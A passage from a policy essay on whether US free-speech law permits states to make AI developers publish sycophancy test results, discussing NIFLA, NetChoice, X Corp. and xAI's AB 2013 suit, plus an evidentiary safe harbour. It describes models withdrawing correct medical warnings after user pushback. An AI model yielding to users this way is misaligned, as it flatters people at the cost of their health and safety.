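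In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court narrowed *Zauderer*. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services including abortion. The Court held, five to four, that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice was about the state's services and abortion was a controversial topic. The Court also rejected a requirement that unlicensed centres disclose that they were unlicensed, even though this was a plain fact about their own business. The state had shown only a hypothetical harm, and an advertisement might have had to carry the notice in as many as 13 languages. A legislature that wants sycophancy rates published should therefore collect evidence of harm first and keep the required statement short.

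### Two defeats for California

California lost two disclosure cases in 2024 in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Judge Milan Smith wrote both opinions.

The first, decided on 16 August, was *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024). A law on children's online safety required websites to prepare reports on how their services might harm children. The court found that this "clearly compels speech by requiring covered businesses to opine on potential harm", as quoted in the National Law Review. It applied strict scrutiny and kept the requirement blocked. AEI, a conservative think tank, welcomed the decision and called the reports "unduly burdensome". In a blog post, *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024), the law professor Eric Goldman calls mandatory risk assessments a "pro-censorship regulatory tool" and expects the ruling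 to help defeat other laws that require them, including laws on AI.

Three weeks later Judge Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, considered AB 587, which made large social media companies report to the state twice a year on whether and how they defined six kinds of content, including hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how many posts they had flagged in each category. The penalty was up to $15,000 per violation per day. A lower court had upheld the duty under *Zauderer*, reasoning that a company only had to report its existing policies. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. It held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they made a company reveal its opinion on contested questions, and that the reporting requirement probably failed strict scrutiny.

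Smith also suggested narrower duties that would still inform consumers, as MediaPost reports in *Court Sides With Musk*. A company could be required to disclose whether it moderated certain categories without having to define them, or to publish a sample of removed posts without having to explain why it removed them. Similarly, an AI developer could be required to disclose whether it had tested for sycophancy, or to publish a sample of the test conversations.

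### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The free speech objection had its first big test for AI on 4 March 2026, when Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013, California's training disclosure law, while xAI's lawsuit continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the decision. Bernal found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information for choosing between products. He wrote that there is "nothing political" about a consumer wanting to know whether a developer trained its model on certain medical data so they can judge how reliable the model is.

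Bernal was inclined to see the required information as factual and uncontroversial. But the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising, so he thought *Central Hudson* fitted better. Under that standard, xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not a likelihood. The company might still prove later in the case that high-level summaries do little to help consumers decide.

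California's legislators may have kept the summaries general to spare companies, but a summary as general as OpenAI's would help almost nobody choose a model. That makes it harder to show that the disclosure directly advances consumers' interests. Requiring a specific figure, such as how often a model withdraws a correct medical warning, would be easier to defend.

xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse Bernal's decision, and the court had not published a ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Legal experts fear that the ruling could also undermine other transparency laws, as Transformer reports in *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. On the other side, a free-speech organisation has defended the law. In a brief described in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative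 AI Systems Are Built*, the Knight First Amendment Institute argued that governments should have "substantial leeway" to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

### A number and a description

Suppose a state is considering two disclosure rules. The first would require a developer to test its model on a named set of 1,000 conversations and publish the percentage of correct medical answers the model withdrew after a user objected. The second would require the developer to describe how its model is "sycophantic" and how this might harm users.

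| Question for a court | Result on the named test | Description of sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Is it commercial speech? | Probably, as a fact about a product for people choosing one | Doubtful, as it asks for an opinion |
| Is it factual and uncontroversial? | Yes, if the test has an answer key | Probably not |
| How heavy is the burden? | One test and one figure | Open-ended |
| Which standard is likely? | *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* | Strict scrutiny |
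| Would the duty survive? | Probably, with evidence of harm | Probably not |

The description closely resembles the duties that California failed to defend in court. The developer would have to interpret a contested word, as platforms did with "extremism", and then give an opinion on harm, as websites did in their reports on children. The state would also struggle to show that it needed the description when it could require developers to publish only the test result. SB 1119's mandatory assessments of the risks to children may be vulnerable for similar reasons, although they concern a company's own chatbot.

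A law that requires developers to publish numbers can still fail a free speech challenge. AB 587's requirement to report counts of flagged posts failed along with the other challenged provisions because the counts depended on the same contested categories. A law that required developers to report "the percentage of sycophantic answers" but left each one to define the term could fail for the same reason. Requiring results from a named test avoids this problem because the developer reports a measurement without adopting anyone's definition of sycophancy.

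The free speech objection is also stronger for tests about how to treat other people, because those questions have no answer key. If a state made a developer publish how often its model endorses users compared with Reddit's readers, the developer could fairly argue that it was being forced to repeat other people's moral views. The state could reduce this risk by requiring neutral wording, such as "endorsed the user in 60 of 100 cases, against 40 for the comparison group", and by letting the developer add its own comment. The first such law would still be safer if it began with medical and other factual questions.

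The Ninth Circuit's ruling, or a later one from the Supreme Court, could change all this. Other courts may also rule differently. The appeals courts for Texas and Florida applied *Zauderer* to disclosure by social media companies before the Supreme Court set their decisions aside on other grounds.

### When a published fault becomes evidence

If a company tests for a fault and finds it, an injured user's lawyer can show the results to a jury. If the woman in the hard case became seriously ill after stopping her medication, a published result showing that the model withdrew warnings 12% of the time would help to prove that the developer knew of the danger. A developer that had never run the test could claim that it didn't know.

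Keeping the results private protects a company in court less than it seems to. Lawyers can demand internal test results once a case begins, and a jury may think worse of a company that hid a fault than of one that disclosed it. Publication can also help a defendant show that it warned people, though a figure deep in a system card is a weak warning. A company protects itself best by not testing at all, but a legal duty to run a particular test removes that option.

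The objection is much stronger for tests the law doesn't require. If developers had to publish the results of every sycophancy test they run on a released model, they couldn't report only the best three of ten, but each additional test would become a legal risk. Developers might run only the required test and miss faults it doesn't cover.

American highway law offers a precedent for a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who meet certain conditions. In the 1970s Congress began paying states to find and fix dangerous stretches of road. States feared that their lists of hazards would help injured drivers sue them, and in 1987 Congress barred courts from admitting such material as evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the protection in 2003, in a case about a fatal crash in Washington state. Plaintiffs could still get accident reports from police who had collected them for other purposes.

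An AI version could make a voluntary test result inadmissible as proof that the model was defective, if the developer published the result promptly and in full. The injured woman could still use her own conversation, the compulsory test results and the company's internal messages. The protection should not cover a developer that falsified a result or knew of a serious danger and did nothing about it. It would be much narrower than the protection for certified models in the early draft of California's SB 813.

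A safe harbour would deprive some injured people of good evidence, and it is uncertain how much extra testing the public would get in return. A state's safe harbour would also apply mainly in its own courts, while OpenAI faces lawsuits from nine states. Only Congress could give developers dependable protection, and it could make that protection conditional on publishing the results.
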